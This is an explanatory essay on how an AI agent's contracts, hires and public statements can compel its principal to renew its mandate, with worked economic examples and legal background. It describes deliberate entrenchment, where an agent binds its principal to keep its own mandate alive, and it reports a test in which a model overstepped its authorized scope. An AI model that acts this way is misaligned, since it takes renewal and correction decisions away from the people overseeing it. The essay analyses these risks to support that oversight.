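# How commitments made by an AI agent can leave its principal little choice but to renew its mandate

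## What renewal is for and how commitments undermine it

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions toward a goal, such as writing code, sending emails or placing orders. Some agents now work for long periods between instructions. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) describes agents that can work for hours, days or weeks, recover from failures and resume where they stopped. The person or organization for whom an agent acts is its principal. The principal gives the agent a mandate, which consists of a goal, powers and a budget for a limited period. During that period there may be check-ins, when the principal is shown the work and makes a decision about it. When the mandate expires, the principal decides whether to extend, change or end it. This decision is called the renewal. By then the agent may have signed contracts, hired people and started projects,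 and ending the mandate may cost so much that the principal extends work it would no longer choose to start.

At the start of 2026, long agent runs still produced rough work. In January, Fortune (2026) reported on a web browser that a swarm of agents had built in a project by Cursor, a maker of coding tools, using OpenAI's model GPT-5.2. The browser was buggy and incomplete. Between August 7 and August 17, dozens of agents running on Anthropic's model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had first proved on paper in 1995. They wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. People in the field had expected this to take years, and the proof is 13 million lines long by Anthropic's count. According to Anthropic's timeline of the run, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the humans involved wrote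 a one-line statement of the goal and then only occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement. Agents also run shops and cafés for the start-up Andon Labs, where they hire staff and manage supplies, as Lichtenberg reported in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026).

### Why a mandate has an end date

Renewal is partly a way to limit spending. Fortune noted that running a swarm for days or weeks was still expensive in January, even after steep price cuts, and the Fermat run produced about six billion tokens, the word fragments in which language models write. An agent that misreads what its principal meant can also do a great deal in two weeks. For that reason, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the published rules for how its models should behave, requires a shutdown timer on every grant of autonomy.

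An end date also means that the agent stops if nobody does anything. OpenAI has been testing the opposite arrangement for its coding agent Codex. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026), relaying a report in Wired, describes a mode in which the agent sets its own follow-up tasks and keeps going until someone puts it to sleep. If the principal is busy or not paying attention, an agent in that mode keeps working, while an agent whose mandate has ended stops and asks whether to continue.

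Human employees often hold wide powers with no expiry date, and organizations accept this because employees are restrained in many other ways. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, lists professional judgment, supervision, approval requirements and the risk of losing one's job or ending up in court. An employee with the formal right to do something will often hold back because it looks wrong in the circumstances. Shajari argues that organizations cannot assume the same of software, which has no career to protect. An expiry date is a crude substitute for a small part of this restraint, because it brings a human back at a known time.

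### What the principal can correct

The goal may have been a mistake. A company might instruct an agent to win as many new subscribers as possible and find after three months that most of them cancel. The agent did what it was told, and continuing to do so would make things worse. Renewal gives the company a date on which to acknowledge the mistake and write a better instruction.

Often the goal is sound and the principal now knows more than it did. The Fermat run shows how quickly estimates of the remaining work can change, in ways that nobody deciding on the first day whether to pay for a month of it could have foreseen. On the fourth day an agent checked a colleague's estimate that one lemma would take a few days, and found that the proof as planned needed a theorem the project had rated at months of work. On the morning of the fifth day the agents' shared plan listed one to three weeks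 of remaining work on another part, a theorem of Barry Mazur's. By mid-afternoon the estimate had fallen to between days and a week, and the agents finished that part at about 9:40 the same evening.

Circumstances can also change while the agent stays the same. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent whose owner tested and approved it under certain assumptions about volatility, liquidity and the quality of market data. A severe disruption can invalidate those assumptions without changing the agent's model, strategy or credentials. The owner might then lower the agent's position limits, require human approval, or restrict it to recommending trades.

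Shajari would not wait for an expiry date to make such changes. In the system the paper proposes, software continually recalculates how much authority the current evidence supports, up to a ceiling that the principal sets. If an agent has queued an order and its limits shrink before the order goes out, a gateway can reject the order as stale. This is faster than periodic renewal and probably better suited to trading. Like renewal, though, it can only restrict what the agent does next, and the principal is still left with any orders that have already gone out.

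### Commitments

A commitment is anything done now that makes some later choice harder or impossible for the principal. Five kinds matter most for agents. A contract obliges the principal to keep paying, or to buy its way out, after the reason for signing has gone. A hire gives someone a livelihood that depends on the work, and often a right to notice or severance pay. The principal loses credibility if it backs out of a public statement, such as a launch date or a promise to customers. A dependency forms when other people or systems come to rely on something the agent runs, so switching it off breaks things the principal may never have thought of as part of the project. A half-finished project ties up money and effort in something that has little use until it is completed and may be a nuisance in the meantime.

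Such commitments are ordinary and build up quickly. Thirteen days into the job, the AI manager of an Andon Labs shop wrote a post titled *On Running a Real Business* that listed consignment deals, relationships with local artists and a book club.

### Money spent and money owed

A kitchen renovation can show how commitments change a renewal decision. Suppose a homeowner hires a project manager for a renovation that should cost $35,000. The manager's mandate covers the first eight weeks, after which the homeowner will review the work and decide whether to continue. By week eight, the manager has spent $20,000 on demolition, pipes and wiring, but the homeowner has taken a job in another city and will sell the house within the year. Finishing the kitchen would cost another $15,000 and add $12,000 to the sale price, so the work apparently should stop.

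But the manager has ordered custom cabinets, and cancelling them would cost $4,000. The room also has no sink, and the homeowner would have to spend $5,000 on a basic sink, stove and counter before anyone would buy the house at its ordinary price.

| | Stop at week eight | Finish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Already spent | −$20,000 | −$20,000 |
| Cancellation fee for the cabinets | −$4,000 | $0 |
| Basic sink, stove and counter | −$5,000 | $0 |
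| Remaining work | $0 | −$15,000 |
| Added to the sale price | $0 | +$12,000 |
| Total | −$29,000 | −$23,000 |

The $20,000 is a sunk cost because the homeowner has spent it and cannot recover it. It appears in both columns, so removing it still leaves finishing $6,000 ahead. The cancellation fee and the makeshift kitchen, $9,000 together, are the exit cost, meaning what the principal must still pay or lose if it stops now. They appear only in the column for stopping, and without them stopping would beat finishing by $3,000.

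So the homeowner renews. This is a compelled renewal, one that the principal chooses only because exit costs have made stopping worse than continuing. The choice is rational because, at week eight, finishing the project costs less than stopping it, even though the homeowner would never have begun it had they known about the move.

If instead the cabinetmaker let customers cancel for free and the old sink were still in place, but the homeowner continued because $20,000 was too much to waste, that would be escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a failing course of action because of what has already gone into it. People in both situations may well say they are too far in to stop. To tell the situations apart, one has to ask what bills would arrive if the work stopped tomorrow, leaving out everything already paid.

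If Anthropic had called off the Fermat run on the sixth day, with more than 10,000 theorems proved, it would have lost the computing time but owed nothing to a landlord, an employee or a customer. Some of the work would also have remained useful. The project's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of its state and stopped working together well, yet Anthropic found that those attempts supplied about 7% of the lines in the final proof, excluding boilerplate. Whatever a principal can reuse or resell is not sunk, so it counts in the decision. A very large project like this eleven-day run can therefore be easier to stop than a small shop with a lease and two employees.

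When a principal is compelled to renew, the renewal also stops being evidence that the principal is satisfied. The homeowner's signature on the extension looks the same as a satisfied customer's. A company that judged its agents by how often principals renew them would count both renewals equally, so it would rate an agent more highly for leaving its principal less choice.

### Binding without disobedience

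The manager in the example did nothing wrong. Made-to-measure cabinets fit the room, and the homeowner had asked for a good kitchen at a fair price. An AI agent can also make it hard for its principal to end the work without doing anything wrong. Suppose an agent with a six-month mandate needs accounting software, and the supplier charges $1,000 a month on a rolling basis or $800 a month for a two-year term. An agent told to keep costs down signs for two years and saves $1,200 during its mandate. If the principal then ends the work at six months, it owes $14,400 for 18 months of software it has no use for.

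The two-year term might still have been the right choice, since it saves $4,800 if the work continues for the full two years, but nobody weighed that outcome against the possibility that the work would end sooner. The saving comes during the mandate, when the agent's instructions apply and the principal will look for results, while the cost comes afterward. An experienced employee might pause before signing a two-year contract in a six-month job, but an agent that follows its instructions faithfully has no particular reason to, unless the instructions mention it. The same problem arises in hiring. An agent whose goal is to open a shop needs staff, and the best candidates may want a permanent job.

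Better obedience does not solve this problem. OpenAI tests whether a model given a very hard or even unachievable task oversteps the limits of what it was asked to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement, and it is important for other reasons. But the software contract was within scope, so an agent with a perfect score could still sign it and bind its principal for eighteen months longer than the principal had in mind.

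An agent might also sign the two-year contract to make its own mandate harder to end. This is deliberate entrenchment. An agent can also become entrenched, meaning hard to replace, as a by-product of its work, and the paperwork is identical in both cases. The entrenchment is deliberate if the agent would have chosen differently had the contract not affected renewal. The agent that was saving money would have signed anyway. OpenAI's rules address the deliberate kind. Its models must not pursue self-preservation, the evasion of shutdown or the gathering of resources as ends in themselves, and may consider such things only where following instructions strictly requires it. A rule about ends does not cover the money-saving agent, because staying in its post was never its aim.

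In an intermediate case, an agent may care nothing for its own survival but still prefer the contract that is harder to leave, because it thinks the project will fail if the principal loses patience in month six. Although it acts for the sake of the goal, it is binding the principal on purpose, because it picked the contract for its effect on the renewal. OpenAI's wording seems to forbid this too, since an agent that takes a decision away from its principal is hardly following instructions. But an agent that sees the goal as its overriding instruction could read the exception more broadly.

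The principal owes the supplier the same $14,400 whatever the agent's motive, though the remedy depends on that motive. An agent that overlooked the cost of leaving can report it accurately when asked, but if the agent chose the contract to keep its mandate, the principal has to get the figure from someone else.

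## The renewal decision in numbers

The homeowner's choice about the kitchen follows a rule that fits any renewal. Let B be the benefit still to come if the work continues, C the cost still to pay, and X the exit cost. Continuing is then worth B − C, and stopping is worth −X. A principal without commitments can stop for nothing, so it continues only if

B − C > 0

A principal with commitments continues if

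B − C > −X

For the homeowner, B − C was −$3,000 and −X was −$9,000. The $20,000 already spent appears in neither inequality.

When B − C lies between −X and 0, the principal renews work that would not be worth starting. Two companies with identical forecasts can therefore make opposite choices if only one has already signed contracts. Economists call this hysteresis. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of foreign companies' sales in the United States, which a rising dollar had encouraged and which persisted after the rise ended.

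### A repair shop with a choice of leases

Suppose a company gives an agent a six-month mandate to open a bicycle repair shop. The agent finds premises, hires mechanics and sells customers prepaid service plans. At the end of the mandate the company will decide whether to run the shop for two more years. It expects those years to bring in $600,000 and cost $400,000, including $120,000 in rent. Just before the renewal a large chain opens on the same street, and the company cuts its revenue estimate to $250,000.

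The agent could choose between two leases. The long lease binds the company for two years. The rolling lease lets the company leave at the renewal without charge, but costs $30,000 more over the two years if it stays. Rent for the first six months is the same under both.

| After the bad news | Long lease | Rolling lease |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remaining benefit (B) | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Remaining cost (C) | $400,000 | $430,000 |
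| **Result of continuing** | **−$150,000** | **−$180,000** |
| Rent owed after stopping | $120,000 | $0 |
| Severance | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Refunds to customers | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| **Result of stopping** | **−$190,000** | **−$70,000** |
| Better choice | Renew | Stop |

Under the long lease, the company owes the $120,000 rent whether or not it keeps the shop open, so for this decision the rent works like a sunk cost even though the payments lie in the future. One can count it under both options, as in the table, or leave it out of both. Without the rent, the company loses $30,000 by continuing and $70,000 by stopping, so continuing is still $40,000 better. Counting the rent only as a cost of stopping makes the case for renewal look $120,000 stronger than it is.

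Whether the rolling lease was worth its price depends on the odds when the agent signed. If the chain stays away, the shop earns $200,000 with the long lease and $170,000 with the rolling one, so flexibility costs $30,000. If the chain comes, the company loses $150,000 with the long lease and $70,000 with the rolling one, so flexibility saves $80,000. Let p be the probability of bad news. The rolling lease is better when

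80,000p > 30,000(1 − p)

which means when p exceeds 30/110, or about 27%. More generally, if flexibility costs k when things go well and saves s when they go badly, it pays once p exceeds k/(k + s).

Below 27%, the agent should take the long lease. If the chain comes anyway, the company will have to renew at a loss even though nobody made a mistake. On its own, then, a forced renewal is weak evidence that the earlier commitment was wrong.

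### Why an agent takes the long lease anyway

An agent told to minimize cost will sign the cheaper lease, just as the agent in the earlier example signed the two-year software contract. It would do so whether the chance of bad news was 5% or 95%.

Even an agent that weighs the risk can be too sure of its plan. Suppose the real chance of bad news is 40% and the agent puts it at 10%. The agent would then estimate that the long lease is worth $165,000 on average and the rolling lease $146,000, so it would choose the long lease. At the real odds, they are worth $60,000 and $74,000. The agent's overconfidence therefore costs the company $14,000 on average, which is small next to the other sums and would be hard to spot in any single case.

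Careful planners make a different error when they plan around a single forecast and leave out the company's ability to react. Suppose good and bad news are equally likely, and the agent bases its plan on the average benefit, $425,000. It calculates that the shop will make $25,000 with the long lease and lose $5,000 with the rolling one, so it prefers the long lease. But with the rolling lease, the company can keep the shop open after good news and make $170,000, or close it after bad news and lose $70,000. The average is a gain of $50,000, twice what the long lease is worth.

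### Option value

Option value is economists' term for the value of being able to choose later, when more is known. The idea entered environmental economics in 1974, through a paper by Claude Henry and another by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher concluded that an efficient policy will generally place some restriction on an activity that may do irreversible environmental damage.

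Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model in its simplest form. Someone must decide whether to develop a tract of land now or preserve it and decide again in the next period, after learning what each use will be worth. Development is permanent. Fisher compares a planner who waits for the news before making the second decision with one who substitutes the average benefit and settles everything at the start. If both preserve the land at first, the planner who waits can expect to do better by

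E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

where E stands for the average over the possible outcomes. The first term is the average result of picking the better use after the news arrives, and the second is the result of picking the use that is better on average. The difference is the option value. It can never be negative, because a planner who learns something can always ignore it. Fisher admits to being among the generations of cost-benefit analysts who used the average anyway.

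In the repair shop example, continuing and stopping take the place of the two uses of the land. With the rolling lease and even odds, choosing after the news is worth $50,000 and choosing beforehand is worth −$5,000, so the option value is $55,000. The company pays $30,000 in extra rent to have this option. With the long lease, the company would continue whatever the news, so the option value is zero.

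Fisher also explains when flexibility is worthless. Postponing a decision helps only if the decision-maker will learn something in the meantime and the decision is still open when they do. A principal that pays extra for a rolling lease and then extends the mandate without looking at new figures has wasted the money. Studying the figures doesn't help either if the agent has already signed everything by then.

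This result holds for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to sign a lease. When a commitment can vary in size and its benefits do not rise in proportion to that size, uncertainty is not always a reason to commit less.

Pindyck applies similar reasoning to a company that can put off an investment. A factory costs $800 and will make one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 now, but next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and the interest rate is 10%. If the company builds today, the factory is worth $300 more than it costs. If the company waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, the opportunity is worth $386 today. The flexibility to wait is therefore worth $86. Pindyck objects to the rule business students usually learn, which is to invest whenever the present value of the expected income exceeds the cost, because building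 uses up the chance to wait, which has a value of its own. Under that rule, the company would build at once. Avinash Dixit and Pindyck developed the theory at length in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*, and Fisher showed that the theory is formally equivalent to the 1974 model of land development.

Waiting can also cost a company money. Pindyck's company should build at once if the chance of a price rise is above 88%. At even odds, it should also build at once if the factory costs less than $642, because the income lost by waiting then outweighs the protection it gives. A company may also need to move before a competitor does. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the general rule that investing is worthwhile only when deferring would cost more than the expected value of the information it would bring.

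The extra margin a company should demand can be large. Pindyck also considers a project whose value fluctuates continuously and which the company can postpone indefinitely. If the interest rate is 4%, the project yields 4% of its value each year, and annual changes in that value have a standard deviation of 20%, Pindyck's formula implies that the company should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. At a standard deviation of 30%, the threshold rises to about 2.8 times the cost. Few of an agent's contracts are as irreversible or as easy to postpone as this project, but an agent that signs as soon as the expected benefit exceeds the price allows no margin.

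### The option to abandon

At a renewal the project is already under way, so the relevant option is to abandon it. *A Note on Abandonment Value and Capital Budgeting* (1970) discusses then-recent work by Robichek and Van Horne, whose rule was to abandon a project once its abandonment value exceeds the present value of its expected remaining cash flows. If a company can sell its equipment on leaving, the abandonment value is positive. An exit cost of X is an abandonment value of −X, and substituting this into the rule gives the renewal inequality.

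The right to abandon resembles a put option, which lets its holder sell something at a fixed price however far the market falls. The working paper *Project Abandonment as a Put Option* treated investment decisions this way, and Myers and Majd (1983), in *Calculating abandonment value using option pricing theory*, likewise applied methods for valuing financial options.

With the rolling lease, the bicycle company can always leave the shop for $70,000. After the bad news, this right saves it $110,000, the difference between stopping and continuing. With the long lease, leaving costs $190,000, and the right to leave is worth nothing unless the remaining benefit falls below $210,000. By signing the long lease, the agent in effect sold the company's option to the landlord for a $30,000 discount. This was a bad sale if the odds of bad news were even, since the option was then worth $55,000, but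 a good one if the chance was 10%, since the option was then worth $11,000.

Options are worth more when outcomes vary more. If the shop's benefit were equally likely to be $700,000 or $150,000, the average would still be $425,000, but the rolling lease's advantage would grow from $25,000 to $45,000. An agent should therefore be willing to pay more for flexibility when a project is harder to predict. Pindyck uses the same principle to explain why oil companies paid more than ever for offshore leases in the mid-1980s but spent less on developing them, when oil prices had fallen and seemed harder to predict.

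### A bad plan made of sensible renewals

Suppose the company with the long lease renews for one year at a time. The first year goes as forecast, with $200,000 in costs and $125,000 in benefits. Then a second competitor arrives, and the expected benefit of the final year drops to $60,000, while the remaining cost is $200,000. Exiting would now cost $150,000, made up of $60,000 in rent, $30,000 in refunds and $60,000 in severance. The severance has grown because the agent hired another mechanic. Continuing would lose $140,000, which is $10,000 less than exiting would cost, so the company renews again.

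The company has lost $215,000 since the first renewal. Stopping then would have cost $190,000, or $70,000 if the agent had taken the rolling lease. Part of the loss was bad luck, and both renewals were correct given the figures the company had. Even so, the company would have rejected at the start any plan to run a failing shop for two years.

A plan is time-inconsistent if the policy that is best at the start is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrate this with a flood plain. The government would rather that nobody built there, but once houses exist, it is worth paying for dams and levees to protect them. People would stay away if they believed the government would never build levees. But they know it will protect the houses once they are there, so they build, and the government then builds the levees.

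In the formal version, a policymaker sets a policy in each of two periods, and other people make decisions in each. In the second period, the policymaker takes the earlier decisions as given and chooses whatever is best from then on. This ignores that people made those decisions with the second policy in mind. Kydland and Prescott show that choosing this way produces the best overall plan only if the later policy has no influence on the earlier decisions, or if those decisions don't affect the final result. They also rule out short-sightedness as the cause, since a policymaker who considers the whole future at every step can still end up building the levees.

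The company could try to prevent the problem by announcing that it will close the shop if the remaining benefit falls below the remaining cost, however much closing costs. That would give the agent a reason to take the rolling lease. But if the agent signs the long lease anyway and the chain comes, carrying out the threat costs the company $190,000, while backing down costs $150,000. The agent can work this out in advance, so it has reason to doubt the threat. An agent that correctly weighed the company's interests would take the rolling lease without a threat whenever the chance of bad news was above 27%. The company needs the threat only for an agent with another aim, such as finishing the project.

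*Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) models a bank that lends to someone with this kind of aim. Every project needs one unit of capital per period. A good project takes one period and a poor one takes two, and the bank cannot tell them apart beforehand. An entrepreneur with a poor project benefits personally from completing it, perhaps in reputation, but is worse off if the bank stops it halfway. Suppose a finished poor project returns 1.4. The bank would not knowingly invest 2 to get 1.4. But after the first period, it loses 1 if it stops and only 0.6 if it lends another unit and collects the 1.4, so it lends again. Entrepreneurs with poor projects foresee this and apply for loans.

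Economists call this a soft budget constraint. *Theories of the soft budget-constraint* (Maskin, 1996) defines it as a situation in which an enterprise can extract more money later than the funder would have considered efficient at the start. The idea came from János Kornai's work on socialist economies, where firms knew the state would cover their losses.

The bank in this model has no exit cost. When it decides whether to lend again, B is 1.4 and C is 1, so even an uncommitted lender would go ahead. Spending money on a project reduces the remaining cost, so the project looks better at each renewal even if nothing about it has improved. An exit cost adds to this effect. If stopping cost the bank 0.3, it would lend again for any return above 0.7.

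Something similar may have happened at Vogtle, a nuclear power project in Georgia. At one hearing, the public interest staff of the Georgia Public Service Commission found the project "uneconomic on a going forward basis by $1.6 billion", according to RTO Insider, a trade publication on electricity markets. They added that with more accurate information from the company, the commission could have made different decisions earlier, before the sunk costs became so daunting. Construction continued, and in later testimony commission staff put the total project cost at $10.8 billion, about 80% above the $6.1 billion the company had projected when it won approval. Yet they found the project economic to finish, provided the company met its current forecasts for cost and completion. Other assumptions may also have changed between the two analyses, so spending may not explain the whole reversal, but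 every dollar spent on useful construction makes this test more likely to favor continuing.

Dewatripont and Maskin show that a bank can make its threat to stop lending believable by having too little money to lend twice. A second bank must then provide the next loan. Because it cannot see how well the first bank has monitored the project, it demands a share of the return that reflects its doubts. The first bank therefore has less reason to monitor, so the finished project is worth less and lending again may no longer pay. Entrepreneurs with poor projects then stay away, but so do some with projects that are slow but highly profitable.

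Principals may have good reason to bind themselves, as Kydland and Prescott's other example illustrates. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone use it, but a government that cancelled patents for this reason would weaken the incentive to invent. Likewise, a company that can walk away from all its commitments without paying anything may be unable to hire good mechanics away from secure jobs. The landlord gives a discount in return for the same kind of assurance.

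### How exit costs grow and shrink

Exit costs jump the day the agent signs the long lease, because the company then owes rent for the whole term, even if the shop has not started doing repairs. The rent part of the exit cost then falls by $5,000 a month. Severance tends to rise as the staff grows and people stay longer. The refund bill goes up when the shop sells service plans and down as customers use them.

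A principal should therefore compare several stopping dates. Suppose that, at the first renewal, another business offers to take over the long lease in three months. The shop's expected loss of $150,000 over two years comes to $6,250 a month, so three more months cost $18,750. The company then pays $70,000 in severance and refunds, for a total of $88,750. Stopping immediately would cost $190,000 and continuing to the end would cost $150,000, so the right decision is to renew for three months. A principal that considered only stopping now or running for two years would miss this option.

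Small commitments can also force a renewal together when none would do so alone. After the bad news, continuing loses $150,000, so the company renews only if exiting costs more than that. The lease adds $120,000 to the exit cost, severance $40,000 and refunds $30,000, for a total of $190,000. A rule that required the agent to ask before making any commitment with an exit cost above $150,000 would not have applied to any of the three.

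Each commitment also makes the next one look cheaper. Suppose the agent has signed the long lease and can now save $5,000 by choosing a two-year equipment contract that would cost $25,000 to cancel. If the chain comes, the company will renew anyway and never pay the cancellation fee. An agent that considers only this scenario and the good one will correctly conclude that the contract saves money in both. But suppose the chain does more damage than expected and the benefit falls to $200,000. Without the equipment contract, the company would lose $200,000 by continuing and $190,000 by stopping, so it would stop. With the contract, it would lose $195,000 by continuing and $215,000 by stopping, so it would renew.

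### What the inequality leaves out

X includes only what the principal pays or loses. If the shop closes, a mechanic who moved to town for the job may lose far more than the severance covers. A principal that cares about this will count the mechanic's loss against stopping, which makes the principal easier to bind. Dewatripont and Maskin reach a similar conclusion about a central lender that aims to benefit society instead of making a profit. That lender also counts the entrepreneur's gain from finishing, so it is even more inclined to keep lending. Continuing can also harm outsiders, and a principal that counts only the harm from stopping will renew too often.

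The inequality also requires a figure for X, which often nobody has worked out. The people best placed to estimate it may want the work to continue. In October 2010, the British prime minister told parliament that cancelling the second of two planned aircraft carriers would cost more than building it, citing written confirmation from the contractor, BAE Systems. In *PAC chair: Carriers could be victim of need to balance books*, the chair of parliament's Public Accounts Committee later said the National Audit Office had found that this account was incomplete. The chair said cancellation was feasible and would have brought significant savings in the medium term.

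Even an accurate reading of the contracts can overstate X, because a creditor may accept less than the full amount. The bicycle company owes its landlord $120,000 under its lease. If the landlord could find another tenant and would settle for $60,000, the exit cost would be $130,000, and stopping would be $20,000 cheaper than continuing. The company will learn this only if someone asks the landlord before the renewal.

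## Contracts, hires and public statements

The repair shop's exit costs were all debts to outsiders: rent to a landlord, severance to mechanics and refunds to customers. The company owes this money even though the agent made the promises. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) point out that the law does not generally recognize an AI agent as a legal person liable for a breach, although the people or companies behind it may be. Luna, the agent that manages Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, wrote in *On Running a Real Business*, "If this store fails, it's my failure," but the landlord would still bill Andon Labs.

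### How an agent binds its principal

A human agent can bind a principal through actual or apparent authority, according to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of the rules US courts apply. An agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to take a certain step. This includes whatever steps the principal's goal requires, so a manager hired to open a shop may buy stock even if nobody mentioned it. An agent has apparent authority when an outsider, such as a supplier, reasonably believes it has authority because of something the principal did. The deal then binds the principal even if the principal had privately forbidden it.

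Suppose the bicycle company tells its agent never to sign a contract longer than six months. It also gives the agent the title of manager and a company email address, and for months it pays a parts wholesaler for whatever the agent orders. If the agent signs a one-year supply agreement with that wholesaler, the company will probably have to honor it, because the wholesaler didn't know about the limit and the company had acted as if the agent could make such deals.

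An agent's apparent authority can outlast its mandate. Under the Restatement, withdrawing an agent's actual authority does not by itself end its apparent authority, which lasts until an outsider can no longer reasonably believe the agent is authorized. If the mandate runs out on June 30 and a scheduled process that nobody switched off sends the usual order on July 2, a wholesaler who has never heard of the expiry date can still expect payment. To prevent this, the company has to identify everyone the agent dealt with and write to them.

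A principal can also bind itself after its agent has acted. If the company learns at a check-in that its agent rented a machine without authority, and keeps using the machine anyway, a court may find that the company has ratified the contract. Ratification makes the contract as binding as if the company had approved it in advance.

The Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, not as an agent in the legal sense, so courts can apply these rules to AI only by analogy. Statutes on electronic commerce reach a similar result more directly. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which every US state except New York has adopted, covers "electronic agents", programs that act without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract for their users even if no person knew what the programs did or read the terms. A program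 and a person can also form a contract. Ordinary contract law still decides whether the two sides agreed and on what, but a company cannot avoid a contract merely by showing that no person reviewed it.

The Act also lets a person undo some mistakes they make while dealing with someone else's program, if the program gave no chance to correct them, but it gives no such right to a company whose own program made the mistake. According to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the employee bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. Unless the seller had reason to suspect an error, Andon Labs was bound by Luna's order.

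In 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that countries can enact. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. However, if the user could not reasonably have expected an action, and the other side knew or should have known this, the other side cannot rely on the action. This exception would help a company whose agent offered $10,000 for a box of candles, but not the company whose agent signed a two-year software contract during a six-month mandate, because suppliers sell such contracts every day.

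### Getting out of a contract

Contracts made under a mandate continue after it ends. Someone at the company must then perform them, pay for them or negotiate a way out.

A minimum term sets how long the company has promised to pay. If the company leaves early, US courts generally award the supplier what it lost, minus what it saved or could reasonably have earned elsewhere. The exit cost therefore depends on how easily the supplier can find another customer. In California, a departing tenant can usually subtract any rent that it proves the landlord could reasonably have recovered by reletting the premises. Leaving a shopfront on a busy street may therefore be cheap, while cancelling an order for custom cabinets may be expensive because they are made to fit one kitchen. Many contracts replace this calculation with a termination fee, so the principal knows in advance what exit cost to enter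 in the renewal inequality. Courts may refuse to enforce a fee that amounts to a penalty.

Automatic renewal can create a new commitment without anyone acting. Suppose an agent's mandate runs for a calendar year and ends unless the company renews it. On January 15 the agent signs a one-year contract for security monitoring at $1,000 a month, which renews for another year unless the customer gives 90 days' notice. The last day to cancel falls in mid-October. When the company meets at the end of December to decide on the mandate, that deadline passed more than ten weeks ago, and the company is committed to another $12,000 that it could have avoided by cancelling in early October. New York requires providers to send a reminder before certain service contracts can renew, but most American rules on automatic renewal protect only consumers.

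Mona, an agent built on Google's Gemini, runs a café in Stockholm for Andon Labs. It signed a three-year electricity contract, according to Qahwa World's *Sweden Experiments With a Café Run by an AI Manager*. How long the experiment will last is unclear, according to The Star's *The barista is human*, an Associated Press report. The contract may be a bargain, and electricity costs a small café little compared with rent and wages, so this commitment alone would hardly decide a renewal. Still, as with the two-year software contract, an agent instructed to run a business profitably signed a long contract for a project that might end much sooner.

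Mona also arranged an internet connection and opened accounts with wholesalers for daily bread and bakery orders. If the wholesale accounts have no minimum order, the café can leave them by not ordering. The number of agreements an agent has made is therefore a poor guide to how tightly they bind its principal.

Some duties begin or continue after the work ends. Under Luna's consignment deals, the shop sells artworks that still belong to the artists. If the shop closed, someone would have to return the unsold pieces and pay the artists for the sold ones. Confidentiality clauses and warranties often outlast the contracts that contain them. A principal that switches off its agent and deletes the agent's files when the mandate ends may lose the only complete list of these duties.

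### Hiring

When an agent hires someone, the principal usually becomes the employer, and how hard the decision is to reverse depends heavily on the country. In every US state except Montana, employment is at will by default, so either side can end it at any time for any lawful reason. Swedish law, by contrast, presumes that a job is permanent.

| | California | Sweden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reason the employer needs | Any lawful reason | Objective grounds, which include lack of work |
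| Minimum notice in a small business, first year | None | One month, or two weeks during probation |
| Minimum notice after ten years | None | Six months |
| Severance pay required by law | None | None |

US federal law requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice of big layoffs and closures, but it does not cover a shop with a few employees. The repair shop's obligation to pay $40,000 in severance would therefore have come from the terms of the agent's job offers. An agent competing for good mechanics might well promise several months' pay on dismissal, because the promise attracts applicants during the mandate and costs nothing until someone is dismissed.

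In Sweden a company can close a café that loses money, since lack of work is a valid reason for dismissal, but it must keep paying wages during the notice period. If it resumes similar work within nine months, it may have to offer the jobs first to dismissed staff who had worked there for more than a year. Probation lasts at most six months, so a barista who starts on probation in April automatically gets a permanent job in October unless the employer gives notice before then.

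An employer can owe money before the first day of work. In *Toscano v. Greene Music* (2004), a man resigned from his job because another company had promised him one, but the company then withdrew its promise. A California appeals court held that he could seek the wages he would have earned in his old job, even though his old employer could have dismissed him at any time. The court relied on promissory estoppel, which can make a promise enforceable without a contract if the person who made it should have expected someone to act on it and someone did. An offer an AI agent makes during a video call could have the same effect.

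California also allows double damages against an employer that persuades someone to move for a job with knowingly false statements about how long the work will last. An agent with six months left on its mandate could easily advertise a permanent position. It is unsettled whether a court would treat the agent's information about its own expiry date as the company's knowledge, but telling applicants the date is an easy way to avoid the risk. SFist reported that Luna did not tell candidates at the start of their interviews that an AI would be their only boss.

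### Public statements

An agent that answers customers, publishes posts and talks to journalists makes many statements. Few of them bind anyone, but a statement becomes hard to reverse when people act on it.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told a customer that he could buy a full-price ticket to travel after a death in the family and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterward. The airline's policy did not allow this. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him, which the British Columbia tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and awarded the customer about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The sum is small, but a chatbot can give the same wrong answer to thousands of people before anyone notices.

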